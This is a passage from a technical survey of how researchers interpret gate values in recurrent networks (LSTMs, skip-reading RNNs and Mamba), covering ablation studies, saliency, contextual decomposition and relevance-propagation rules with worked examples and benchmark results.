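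At a singular subject, the singular unit's forget gate drops, which clears the old memory, and its input gate opens to store the new value. Over the following words the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so "cars" cannot overwrite what the unit stored at "boy". The output gate opens just before the verb. The plural unit's gates do the same for plural subjects. The only exception to this pattern is that the input gate is still partly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this delay helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

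They also found a unit that is active from the subject to the verb in many kinds of sentence. Its connections push the number units' forget gates up and their input gates down, with weights 7 to 16 standard deviations from the average. The test sentences draw their subjects and intervening nouns from separate lists, so the gates might be responding to particular words, but the connections suggest that they respond to sentence structure.

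This is much stronger evidence than a gate norm. The number units' weights to the output layer favour one verb form over the other, which shows what the units store, and the ablation shows that the output depends on them. The subject itself also matters. The sentences come in matched versions, and the model is right for 87.2% of those like "The boy near the cars" and 99.0% of those like "The boys near the cars". It must therefore be right for both versions in at least 86.2% of the pairs, where changing only the subject's number reverses its choice of verb form. A norm over the layer would hide nearly all of this, because a single gate barely affects it. If 649 input gates are at 0.4 and the remaining one goes from 0 to 1, the norm rises from 10.19 to 10.24, or half a percent.

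Lakretz and colleagues removed whole units, which does not isolate the effect of an input gate opening at the subject. Closing only that gate at that word would isolate it. They also found that the number units almost always held the right number, even when the model chose the wrong verb. They suspect interference from other units that track the number of the last noun. They identified ten of these, and removing them hurt accuracy in the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten units did. So a unit's gates can single out the right word while the prediction depends on something else.

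### Changing the precision of the gates

Li and colleagues added noise during training to push input and forget gates towards 0 or 1, which slightly improved translation. Making the sigmoid five times steeper without adding noise scored 29.73 BLEU from German to English, below the ordinary network's 31.00, so steepness alone does not explain the improvement. A steeper sigmoid amounts to starting with larger weights, and training can undo it.

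They then rounded the trained weights that feed the input and forget gates to multiples of 0.5. The ordinary network lost 2.35 BLEU, or 9.03 when they also limited these weights to between −1 and 1. The network trained with noise lost only 0.51 in both cases. The shape of the sigmoid explains much of the difference. Adding 0.4 to its input moves a gate from 0.5 to 0.60, but moves a gate at 0.95 only to 0.966.

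Li and colleagues called the intermediate values of ordinary gates ambiguous, but the rounding result suggests that the ordinary network depends on them quite closely. It does not show which words depend on them, because rounding alters the gates at every word at once. Li and colleagues also averaged the gates word by word, but they did not remove any words to see whether the translation changed, so the averages don't show this either.

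### Networks that skip tokens

An LSTM gate never closes completely, but some networks make a hard decision to skip a token. Campos, Jou and colleagues (2017), in *Skip RNN*, added a gate $u_t$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$
s_t = u_t\, S(s_{t-1}, x_t) + (1 - u_t)\, s_{t-1}.
$$

Here $s_t$ is the network's whole state and $S$ is its ordinary update. When $u_t$ is 0, the network copies its state unchanged. After each update, it computes a number between 0 and 1 from the state and adds that number to a running total at every step. When the total reaches 0.5, the network reads the token at that step and starts again. If the number is 0.1, the network skips four tokens and reads the fifth.

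The decision to skip a token therefore depends only on earlier tokens. A skipped token affects neither the state nor the decision, so replacing it with any other token leaves the output unchanged, as long as no other part of the system reads it. An ordinary LSTM gate does not guarantee this, whatever its value. Deleting a skipped token can still change the output, because every later token moves one place earlier and the network then reads different tokens.

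*Neural Speed Reading with Structural-Jump-LSTM* (Hansen et al., 2019) describes a network in which the guarantee is weaker. A small component receives each word's embedding, the LSTM's last output and the previous decisions, then decides whether the LSTM should skip the word. If it skips "fine" in a review, the LSTM's state does not change. But the LSTM might have read "dreadful" in the same place, so the output can depend on a skipped word. If the decisions involve no random sampling, the skip guarantees only that replacing "fine" with another word the component would also skip changes nothing.

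This network can also jump ahead to the next comma or semicolon, the end of the sentence or the end of the text. No component processes the words in between, so replacing one has no effect unless it adds or removes punctuation that changes where the jump lands.

In either network, reading a token is only weak evidence that the network relies on it. Campos and colleagues used a task where the network reads a sequence of 50 numbers and has to add the two that are marked. The first marked number is always among the first five, and the second is in the last half. An LSTM with learned skipping solved the task while reading 54% of the sequence, or about 27 numbers, and it never missed a marked one. The other 25 or so numbers it read were not part of the sum. The network decides whether to read a number before seeing it, so it has to read wherever a marked number might appear.

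Campos and colleagues compared learned skipping with random skipping at similar rates. On the adding task, even a GRU that randomly skipped 2% of the numbers failed. The bar was very high, however. A perfect adder that missed 2% of the marked numbers would have an error of 2% of the variance of the answers, and the task counted as solved only at 1% or less. The other tasks give a more informative comparison:

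| Task and network | Share read | Reads everything | Learned skipping | Random skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit images, LSTM (accuracy) | About 50% | 91.0 | 97.3 | 89.3 |
| Digit images, GRU (accuracy) | About 50% | 96.8 | 97.6 | 91.2 |
| Actions in video, GRU (mean average precision) | About 60% | 8.70 | 8.76 | 8.81 |
| Actions in video, GRU (mean average precision) | About 10% | 8.70 | 7.95 | 7.09 |

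Learned skipping is clearly better for the digits, where the network skips much of the blank border. For video, it is better only when the network reads few frames, probably because neighbouring frames are so alike that it hardly matters which ones the network skips.

There is no such comparison for text. On film reviews cut or padded to 400 words, the LSTM with learned skipping read 186 words on average and scored 86.2%, against 86.8% for an LSTM that read everything. Hansen and colleagues' network read only 19.7% of the text of film reviews and matched the full LSTM's 88.2%. On an encyclopedia dataset it read 17.5% and scored 98.5%, against 97.2% for the full LSTM. They argue that the skips must be meaningful, because accuracy would drop significantly if the network skipped important text. That does not follow if the text is redundant, since a review may express the same opinion ten times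 and a random fifth of its words might give nearly the same accuracy.

Which words the model skips also depends on the penalties set in training. Hansen and colleagues' training reward penalized skipping a word half as much as reading it, and did not penalize jumping over it. The LSTM continued to train while it learned to skip, so the words it skipped do not show what an LSTM that reads everything relies on.

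### Dropping tokens by step size in Mamba

Mamba belongs to the state-space family of recurrent language models. Its step size $\Delta_t$ enters the update of each entry of the state twice, once for forgetting and once for writing:

$$
h_t = e^{A\Delta_t}\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t ,
$$

where $A$ is a learned negative number and the model computes $B_t$ and the positive number $\Delta_t$ from the current input. If $A$ is −1, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and adds very little of the new token. A step size of 2 keeps 14% and adds 200 times as much, for the same $B_t x_t$. Unrolling the equation gives token $j$ the weight

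$$
\Delta_j\, e^{A(\Delta_{j+1} + \dots + \Delta_t)} ,
$$

which corresponds to the accumulated weight in an LSTM.

*DeciMamba* (Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2024) uses this expression to explain why Mamba fails on texts much longer than those it trained on. The sum in the exponent grows with each token, so an early token's contribution to the state keeps shrinking. With $A$ at −1 and an average step size of 0.001, that contribution falls to 14% of its original size after 2,000 tokens and to about a ten-millionth after 16,000.

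Ben-Kish and colleagues discard tokens partway through the network. The early layers process the whole text. At a chosen layer, the method averages each token's step size over the channels, keeps a set number of tokens with the highest averages, and drops the rest. They justify this by treating the step size as a measure of a token's importance.

A small Mamba model fine-tuned to find a five-digit code hidden in 2,000 tokens of text was tested on longer texts. Ordinary Mamba always found the code in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, found it 80% of the time at 16,000, and never found it at 32,000. With token dropping, the model always found it, even at 128,000. In another test, models trained to pick the relevant document out of 11 had to pick it out of 100, and dropping tokens raised accuracy from 5.7% to 37.0%. With 10 documents, it made almost no difference. On a benchmark of long-text tasks,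 token dropping improved a larger model's results on most tasks but made it worse at summarising meetings and dialogues.

These gains could come simply from shortening the text, so the most important comparison is with other ways of choosing tokens. Ben-Kish and colleagues made this comparison on long books, measuring the perplexity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Keeping the tokens with the largest step sizes worked best, keeping those with the longest vectors was somewhat worse, and keeping random tokens was worse still. But on the longest texts, even dropping tokens at random beat keeping them all, so a large part of the benefit there evidently comes from having fewer tokens, regardless of which ones are kept.

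Every token the method keeps causes forgetting in proportion to its step size, so at the layer where tokens are dropped, keeping those with the largest step sizes causes more forgetting on average than keeping any other set of the same size. This selection still does better than random choice, so step size must carry real information about which tokens are useful. Vector length also gave a good result, which suggests that the size of the content matters too, and Ben-Kish and colleagues thought that combining the two measures might work better than either alone.

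The ranking depends on the layer. In the code-finding task, the model failed completely when token dropping started at layer 8 of 24, and did best when it started at layer 12. In the early layers, the step sizes were well above zero for all tokens, which agrees with Yarden and colleagues' finding that gates in Mamba-2 respond to relevance only after several layers. In layer 16, the step sizes marked the exact position of the code, but they became noisy beyond about 10,000 tokens.

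*Training-free Token Reduction for Vision Mamba* later used the same measure for image patches. Swapping gate values, as Yarden and colleagues did, comes closer to testing the gates themselves than DeciMamba's method of dropping tokens, because dropping changes which tokens the later layers receive.

Dropping a token at layer 12 also differs from deleting it from the text, because the earlier layers have already passed some of its information to later tokens. The model may therefore still rely on a token that the method discards. To show that a large step size marks a token the model relies on, one would need to remove the tokens with the largest step sizes from the input and check that this does more damage than removing the same number at random.

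## Scores that trace a prediction back through the gates

Several groups have looked for important tokens by working back from the output score to the words through the network's equations, without deleting any tokens. Each method needs a rule for when a gate multiplies another value, because both factors depend on the text and either could account for the result.

### Word saliency

The simplest of these scores is saliency, the size of the derivative of the output score with respect to each entry of a word's embedding. It is large when a small change to that entry would greatly change the output score.

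Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, computed saliency for a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a BiLSTM that classified sentiment in film reviews. In "I hate the movie", all three had high saliency at "hate". Saliency was more concentrated on that word in the LSTM than in the simple network, and the BiLSTM had almost none elsewhere. They write that this sharper focus is "presumably due to the gates structures", which filter out less relevant information.

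They did not test that presumption. They neither examined the gates nor trained an LSTM without them. An LSTM also differs from a simple recurrent network in having a memory cell. They also tried a measure that uses no gates, the squared distance between a word's embedding and the average embedding of the sentence. This measure also picked out the sentiment words well, so a heatmap that peaks at "hate" is weak evidence that the gates selected that word.

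One of their own examples shows that saliency can mislead. In "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simple network had high saliency only in the second clause. Yet it classified the whole sentence as very negative and "though the plot is interesting" alone as positive, so it must have relied on the first clause. A derivative measures the response to a small change, and that response can be tiny even when removal would have a large effect. If a unit outputs $\tanh(c)$ and $c$ is 3, the slope is about 0.01, but setting $c$ to 0 lowers the output by 0.995.

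### The saliency of the gates themselves

Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018), in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, applied the same idea to the gates. They trained ESIM, a leading natural language inference model at the time, on SNLI. ESIM processes each sentence with a BiLSTM, aligns the words of the two sentences with attention, and processes the result with a second BiLSTM. For every word, the researchers plotted the norm of each gate beside the norm of its saliency, which is the derivative of the decision's score with respect to that gate.

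Their premise is "A kid is playing in the garden". They paired it with three hypotheses, all of which the model labelled correctly:

- "A kid is taking a nap in the garden" (contradiction)
- "A kid is having fun in the garden with her family" (neutral)
- "A kid is having fun in the garden" (entailment)

In the neutral example, both the gate values and their saliency were high at "with her family". The prediction clearly relied on this phrase, because deleting it produces the third hypothesis and changes the model's label from neutral to entailment. The example therefore supports reading gate values as evidence of which tokens the model relies on.

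The contradiction example is less clear. Saliency was high at "taking" and "in" in the first LSTM, and settled mainly on "nap" in the second. Ghaeini and colleagues describe this shift in terms of saliency and do not say that the gates were unusually high at "nap". They found that the saliency curves differed greatly between the examples, but they did not measure how closely gate values follow saliency. They did see a clear mismatch for attention, since the attention maps for the three hypotheses looked alike while the saliency of the attention did not. Their evidence on gates comes from three sentence pairs that share one premise, and the backward LSTM sometimes focused on different words from the forward one.

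The LSTM equations show why a gate's value and its saliency can differ. Write $\delta_t$ for the derivative of the score $s$ with respect to the cell state $c_t$, including every later effect. Then

$$
\frac{\partial s}{\partial i_t} = \delta_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad
\frac{\partial s}{\partial f_t} = \delta_t \odot c_{t-1}.
$$

The saliency of the input gate is the size of the content multiplied by the sensitivity of everything downstream. It includes the factors that a gate norm leaves out, but not the gate's own value. In the earlier three-token example, with the final cell state as the score, the input gates are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 and their saliencies are 0.045, 0.81 and 0.2. Token 2 has both the largest saliency and the largest contribution. Multiplying each gate by its saliency gives the exact sizes of the three contributions, which are 0.0405, 0.243 and 0.12.

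High saliency alone does not prove reliance. A gate of 0.01 in front of a large content vector can have high saliency because opening it would change the output, even though the network stored almost nothing. A word with both a high gate and high saliency is a better candidate, but taking norms weakens this test. In a layer with two units, if one has a gate of 1 and a saliency of 0 and the other has a gate of 0 and a saliency of 1, the gate and saliency vectors both have a norm of 1, although neither unit contributes anything.

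Ghaeini and colleagues also noticed that saliency tended to agree across an LSTM's gates, and therefore suggested interpreting the gates together. The agreement arises partly because the input and forget gates share the factor $\delta_t$, so the gates do not independently confirm each other.

### Word scores with the gates as multipliers

Murdoch and Szlam's word scores use the gate values directly. Let $v$ be the classifier's weight vector for one class and $T$ the last position. The first of their two scores for word $j$ is

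$$
\beta_j = \exp\big(v \cdot [\,o_T \odot (\tanh c_j - \tanh c_{j-1})]\big).
$$

The differences telescope, so the word scores multiply to $\exp(v \cdot h_T)$, the quantity from which the classifier computes the class probability. A score above 1 raises this quantity and a score below 1 lowers it.

To account for later forgetting, the second score replaces each cell state with the part of it that remains at the end. In terms of the accumulated weights $w_k^T$, it is

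$$
\gamma_j = \exp\Big(v \cdot \Big[\,o_T \odot \Big(\tanh \sum_{k=1}^{j} w_k^T \odot \tilde{c}_k - \tanh \sum_{k=1}^{j-1} w_k^T \odot \tilde{c}_k\Big)\Big]\Big).
$$

For the three-token example, with the output gate and the classifier weight both set to 1, the exponents are:

| Token | First score | Score with later forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.040 |
| 2 | −0.311 | −0.240 |
| 3 | 0.139 | 0.117 |

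The later forget gates removed most of token 1's content, and the correction halves that token's score. It also takes away the credit token 2 had received for erasing token 1, although that erasure is part of token 2's effect.

Murdoch and Szlam then turned the scores into rules. They collected phrases in which every word scored above 1.1. For each phrase, they multiplied the scores of its words, averaged the product over every occurrence, and divided the average for one class by the average for the other. They ranked the phrases, such as "worst customer service ever", by this ratio. A simple classifier goes down the list and returns the class of the first phrase it finds in the text.

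On Yelp reviews, which average 160 words, these rules reached 86.5% accuracy with the corrected scores, 81.2% with the uncorrected scores and 65.0% with scores based on derivatives. The LSTM itself reached 95.3%. In finding answers in articles about films, the rules reached 74.3%, 69.4% and 57.4%, against 80.1% for the LSTM. On single-sentence film reviews, correcting for later forgetting did not improve accuracy, which makes sense because there is less text over which to forget.

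The comparison supports including forget gates in a word's score. But it is only indirect evidence about what the LSTM relies on, since the accuracies measure agreement with the true labels. A phrase like "never go back there" would make a good rule even if the LSTM's prediction depended on other words.

### Splitting the state between a phrase and the rest

Both of Murdoch and Szlam's scores take the gates and contents as given. If "not" changes the gate at "good", the result counts towards "good". Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, tried to separate such effects with contextual decomposition. They choose a phrase and split every state into a part due to the phrase alone and a remainder that involves other words:

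$$
h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c .
$$

The phrase's score for a class is $v \cdot \beta_T$. (The symbols $\beta$ and $\gamma$ now stand for parts of a state, not for word scores.)

To carry the split through a gate, they first divide the gate's value among its causes. For two inputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a tanh, the share of $y_1$ is

$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big],
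$$

the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second. They treat the sigmoid similarly, with the bias always first. A gate then becomes a sum of parts from the current word, the phrase so far, the other words and the bias. Multiplying this sum by the parts of the content gives a set of cross-terms. A term that involves only the phrase, with or without a single bias, goes to $\beta$, and everything else goes to $\gamma$.

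Consider "not good" in a single unit that counts towards a positive review. Suppose the input gate at "good" is $\sigma(1 - 2)$, where 1 comes from "good" and −2 comes from "not" through the hidden state, and the content is 0.8 and depends on "good" alone. The gate is 0.269, made up of 0.5 from the bias, 0.190 from "good" and −0.421 from "not". The unit stores 0.215. The scores at this step are:

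| Phrase | Amount stored that counts as the phrase's own |
|---|---|
| "good" | (0.5 + 0.190) × 0.8 = 0.552 |
| "not" | 0 |
| "not good" | 0.215 |

"Not" scores zero by itself because its effect on the gate multiplies content from a word outside the phrase being scored. Subtracting the separate scores of "not" and "good" from the score of "not good" reveals this effect as an interaction of −0.337. Someone who read the gate at "good" instead would find a low value, conclude that "good" hardly mattered, and miss the effect of "not".

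Murdoch and colleagues found such interactions in a trained LSTM. The scores clearly separated negations that make a phrase positive ("isn't a bad film") from those that make it negative ("isn't very interesting"). In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The other methods they tried scored "favorite" as neutral or negative.

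That last result does not necessarily mean the other methods failed, because a word can be positive in general and still push this prediction down in its context. Murdoch and colleagues judged the scores by how well they matched human sentiment labels or the coefficients of a separate word-counting model, which tests plausibility more than faithfulness. The newer method's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with those coefficients on film reviews, compared with 0.49 for Murdoch and Szlam's scores, but on Yelp the newer method was slightly lower, at 0.52 compared with 0.56.

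How to assign cross-terms is also partly a choice. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) generalises the method and counts 15 cross-terms from the forget and input gates. If each gate and the content divide into a part from the phrase, a part from the rest and a bias, the forget gate's three parts multiply the two parts of the old cell state to give six products, and the input gate's three parts multiply the content's three to give nine. The phrase's score depends on which of the 15 are assigned to it. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) describes the division of credit between a phrase and its interactions as a source of approximation error. Murdoch and colleagues also left the output gate whole, because splitting it did not improve their results, so a phrase gets no credit for opening or closing that gate.

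### Relevance rules for a gate and its signal

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and distributes it backwards through the network as relevance. The total stays the same at each layer, apart from small losses. Where the network adds values, each value receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the sum. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a sum with a relevance of 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5.

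A product has no such natural division. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compare four rules for dividing relevance between a gate $\sigma(z_g)$ and the signal $\tanh(z_s)$ it multiplies. Here $R$ is the relevance of the product, and the last column applies each rule to "not good", with $z_g = -1$, $z_s \approx 1.10$ and $R = 1$.

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Gate's share for "not good" |
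|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | $0$ | $R$ | 0 |
| Proportional | $\frac{z_g}{z_g+z_s}R$ | $\frac{z_s}{z_g+z_s}R$ | about −10 |
| Absolute | $\frac{\lvert z_g\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R$ | $\frac{\lvert z_s\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R$ | 0.48 |
| Half | $0.5R$ | $0.5R$ | 0.5 |

The proportional rule can give two inputs very large shares of opposite sign when the inputs nearly cancel. Arras and colleagues had to add a much larger stabilising constant for this rule than for the others.

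Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) introduced the rule that assigns all of a product's relevance to the signal in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*. They argued that the gate already determined the size of the product during the forward pass, and therefore how much relevance the product receives from the layer above. Giving the gate a further share would treat it as information, when its function is to control the flow of information.

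The 2019 paper adds a mathematical justification, which models the relevance of the product as

$$
\hat{R}(z_g, z_s) = k\,\sigma(z_g)\tanh(z_s)
$$

with $k$ constant, and expands it around the nearest point where it equals zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the only way to make the product vanish is to set $z_s$ to 0. The nearest such point leaves $z_g$ unchanged, so the gate's term in the expansion is zero. The signal's term is $k\,\sigma(z_g)\,z_s$, which is exact if the signal has no tanh. With the tanh it is an approximation, and for "not good" it gives 1.10 where the true factor is 0.8.

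This justification depends on comparing the actual product with no signal at all. The answer changes if we compare the product with its value for "good" without "not", which is the natural comparison for finding out what "not" does. The content is then the same and the gate is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ instead of 0.27, so the whole difference is due to the gate.

Gates still affect the result under the zero rule. If the content does not depend on earlier hidden states, Arras and colleagues show that the relevance a token receives through one unit is

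$$
R_j = k \Big(\prod_{t=j+1}^{T} f_t\Big)\, i_j\, \tilde{c}_j ,
$$

where $k$ is the same for every token. Apart from $k$, this is the token's term in the expansion of the cell state. LRP therefore uses gate values, but it does not support ranking tokens by them.

### When a token acts only by setting a gate

Under the zero rule, a token gets no credit for opening or closing a gate. Arras and colleagues demonstrated the consequence with a small game in which an agent moves along a row of squares and must pick up a moneybag before any coins it collects will count. They trained an LSTM to predict the final reward from the record of a game. The network learned to store the fact that the agent had the moneybag, and this stored information opened the input gate of a unit that counted coins.

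When all relevance went to the signal, the coins received relevance but the moneybag did not. With the proportional or half rule, the moneybag and the moves leading up to it also received relevance. A small amount of relevance was lost in the network.

The zero rule gives a reasonable answer, "the coins", if the question is what the predicted reward is made of. But if the question is which events the prediction relies on, leaving out the moneybag is an error, because the predicted reward would collapse without it. The gate reading is supposed to answer the second question.

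The gate values would not have answered this question either. In this network, the input gates receive only the previous hidden state, so the network sets them before it processes the current event. A high gate value at a coin shows that something earlier mattered, and it would be just as high without the coin.

The zero rule handles negation better than the game would suggest, although negation seems to pose the same problem in language. In 2017, Arras and colleagues applied the rule to a BiLSTM trained on film reviews and computed relevance for the class "very negative". "Not" and "n't" received positive relevance before "good", "funny" and "worth", and negative relevance before "horrible" and "waste".

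The credit must have reached these words through the contents, because the gates received none. A BiLSTM allows this in both directions. Its backward half processes "good" before "not", so the content it computes at "not" can already reflect the word being negated. In the forward half, "not" can change the content at "good" through the hidden state. The simplified LSTMs of Levy and colleagues lack these routes because their content depends only on the current input. In a single forward layer of this kind, "not" can change what is stored at "good" only through the gates, and the zero rule would miss that part of its effect. Zero relevance at a negation word therefore does not show that the word had no effect on the prediction.

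Giving gates a fixed share is not enough to fix this in an ordinary LSTM. In word-deletion tests, the proportional, absolute and half rules ranked words little better than chance. For the half rule, one likely reason is that each forget gate on the way back takes half of the relevance travelling along the memory. After ten tokens, less than 0.1% is left for the stored word, even if every forget gate was 1 and the network forgot nothing.

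The network in the moneybag game avoids this loss because it has no forget gates. It is one of three modified designs that Arras and colleagues propose to make relevance easier to trace. The first fixes the forget gate at 1 and makes all contents positive. It also connects the words only to the contents, and the hidden states only to the remaining gates. The second, used in the game, also removes the output gate, and the third has no gates at all. Arras and colleagues suggest that these networks could solve the same problems as a standard LSTM, perhaps with more memory cells, but leave the question of how powerful they are to future work.

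### Relevance in newer recurrent models

LRP also needs a rule for products in other architectures. Transformers, for example, multiply attention weights by value vectors. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) traces LRP's extension from image networks to recurrent networks, Transformers and state-space models.

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, adapted the method to Mamba. The values that control writing, forgetting and reading in Mamba depend on the input, and this dependence adds a term to the backward pass that breaks the conservation of relevance. They remove the term by treating the values as constants:

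$$
h_t = [\bar{A}_t]_{\text{const}}\, h_{t-1} + [\bar{B}_t]_{\text{const}}\, x_t .
$$

This is close to the zero rule for LSTM gates. The step size $\Delta_t$, which DeciMamba uses to rank tokens, still scales what passes through $\bar{A}_t$ and $\bar{B}_t$, but a token gets no relevance for its effect on $\Delta_t$.

Mamba has another gate, which multiplies the output of the recurrent part. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues apply the half rule to this product. If both factors of a product are proportional to the input, as in $y = (2x)(3x)$, then multiplying the derivative by the input gives $2y$, which counts the output twice. Halving it restores the total. They compared this rule with giving the gate no relevance, and scored each version by the difference between the results of removing the least relevant inputs first and removing the most relevant first. The half rule scored 1.98 against 1.58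 on film reviews and 4.72 against 3.59 on images.

This is the reverse of the result for LSTMs, and the type of gate may explain it. Mamba's output gate has the form $z\,\sigma(z)$ instead of a sigmoid, so it can be zero or negative and has no upper limit. The argument that only the signal can bring the product to zero fails for such a gate, and the gate can carry content of its own. The right rule for a gate therefore depends on its activation function.

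Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, give the controlling values their own share of the relevance. Their method explains the difference between a model's score for an image and its score for a reference, such as an image of random noise. If a product $ab$ changes from $a_0b_0$, they assign to $a$

$$
R_a = b_0\,\Delta a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta a\,\Delta b ,
$$

and treat $b$ in the same way. Applied to "not good", with "good" alone as the reference, such a rule would give the whole change to the gate, since the content does not change.

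They tested the method on VMamba, a family of image models based on Mamba. In one of these models, they checked the shares by resetting either the controlling values or the content to reference values, one block at a time, and measuring the change in the score. With noise images as the reference, the relevance of the controlling values had a rank correlation of −0.09 with the effect of resetting them. The correlation was 0.29 for the content that enters the memory and 0.25 for the step size, one of the controlling values, on its own.

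The mismatch was greater for the memory as a whole. On 250 images, information carried from one step to later ones accounted for 30% of the score difference on average. When Kakati and Puhan stopped the model from carrying it, the score rose by 29% of that difference. For very small changes, relevance matched the effect of intervening almost perfectly, so the mismatch comes from interactions that appear only when the change is large. The shares also depend on the reference. The memory's share was 10% with a plain image of average colour and 56% with a blurred copy of the original. Kakati and Puhan say that their decomposition accounts for the score difference and does not estimate what an intervention would do.

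## Tests in which the decisive inputs are known or removed

The methods that trace a score back through the gates often disagree, and an ordinary text gives no way to tell which is right. If a method gives "dreadful" no relevance, either the method has failed or the network ignored the word. Human judgement does not settle this either. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, give the example of the surname "Kolstad", which appears 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts. Eleven of those appearances are in posts about electronics, so a topic classifier has probably learned to use the name. One explanation method marked it as relevant in such a post, but the human annotator did not.

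Researchers have therefore built tests in which they know the decisive inputs because they wrote the rule, inserted the clue or set the network's weights by hand. When they do not know which inputs are decisive, they delete words and measure how much the model's predictions worsen.

### Arithmetic with a single unit

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers in a longer sequence. Each step is a pair of values. The two decisive steps contain a number followed by zero, and every other step contains zero followed by a random number that the network has to ignore. They left out separate marker tokens because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should receive.

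Each network has one hidden unit and 17 learned parameters. For each task, Arras and colleagues kept 50 networks that had learned it almost perfectly. They trained the networks on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14.

In the subtraction task the output is the first number minus the second. A correct method gives the first number a relevance equal to its value, gives the second a relevance equal to minus its value, and gives the other steps nothing. The ideal correlations are therefore 100% and −100%:

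| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of relevance at the two decisive steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, all to the signal | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient times input | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
| Relevance, half rule | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| Relevance, absolute rule | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
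| Relevance, proportional rule | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

Gradient times input multiplies each input value by the derivative of the output with respect to that value. Occlusion sets an input to zero and records how much the output changes. An even spread of relevance over 13 or 14 steps would give the two decisive steps about 15% of the total, and the proportional and absolute rules did no better than that at finding them.

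Addition was easier. The first four methods in the table all had correlations above 99.9% with both numbers, while the three rules that share relevance with gates again did badly. Arras and colleagues point out that a network can add numbers in any order, but to subtract it has to store which number came first, and it uses its gates to do that.

They attribute the failure of contextual decomposition to saturation, especially of the gates. The method divides a gate's value among its causes, and this division becomes inaccurate when the gate is close to 0 or 1. For example, if one cause contributes −6 to the sum inside a gate and another contributes 3, the gate is almost closed, at 0.05, but the method splits that value into 0.5 from the bias, −0.70 from the first cause and 0.25 from the second. A token credited with only some of these parts can receive a score many times larger than what the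 gate let through.

They explain the occlusion result by saying that every training example had two decisive numbers, so the network handles inputs poorly when one is missing. This does not explain why three-quarters of the relevance fell on steps that should not matter. That may be because a blanked step is a pair of zeros, which never occurs in training. Training examples have a zero in the second place only when the number is decisive, so the network may process the blank as a decisive number.

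The sharing rules do not measure how large a gate is, so their poor results are not evidence against reading gate values. Under the half rule, for example, a gate gets the same share whether its value is 0.1 or 0.9, while the rule that gives gates no relevance still uses their values as multipliers. Arras and colleagues did not include gate norms in their comparison. A simple test would be to check whether the two largest input gates occur at the two decisive steps in the same networks.

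### Deleting words from film reviews

Arras and colleagues also tested the methods on the BiLSTM that Li, Chen and colleagues had used for their saliency plots. This model sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Arras and colleagues deleted up to three words from each of the 1,849 test sentences that had at least ten words, in the order given by each method.

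In one version, they started from correctly classified sentences and deleted the most relevant words first, which should lower accuracy. In the other, they started from misclassified sentences and deleted the words that counted most against the true class, which should raise accuracy. They scaled the change in accuracy so that deleting random words scores 0 and deleting words chosen by occlusion scores 100.

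| Method | Most relevant words first | Least relevant words first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, change in probability | 100 | 100 |
| Relevance, all to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, change in raw score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Gradient (saliency) | 35 | −18 |
| Relevance, proportional rule | 15 | 11 |
| Relevance, absolute rule | −1 | −1 |
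| Relevance, half rule | −3 | 3 |

Occlusion has an advantage here because it ranks words by nearly the same operation the test uses. The 97 for the zero-relevance rule is more impressive because that method never removes a word.

The two tests give different results for several methods. Contextual decomposition failed at subtraction but does well here, while gradient times input was nearly perfect at subtraction but reaches only 66 here. Saliency does worse than chance in the second column because its scores are never negative, so the lowest ones go to words that hardly matter, such as articles, rather than to words that count against the class. A gate norm is never negative either, so it would have the same problem.

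### Hybrid documents and verb agreement

Poerner and colleagues tested explanation methods without deleting words. In one test, they shuffled sentences from different documents, joined them ten at a time and had a network classify each result. An explanation method scores a hit if the word it ranks highest for the predicted class comes from a document with that label. They used Yelp reviews with two classes and newsgroup posts with twenty.

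Their other test uses subject-verb agreement. A network reads a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. When the prediction is right, a method scores a hit if it ranks the subject highest. The percentages of hits for the GRU and LSTM include:

| Method | Yelp, GRU | Yelp, LSTM | Newsgroups, GRU | Newsgroups, LSTM | Agreement, GRU | Agreement, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
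| Relevance, all to the signal | 92 | 91 | 82 | 79 | 90 | 86 |
| Word scores with later forgetting | 79 | 92 | 75 | 77 | 84 | 86 |
| Gradient times input | 88 | 81 | 79 | 59 | 81 | 73 |
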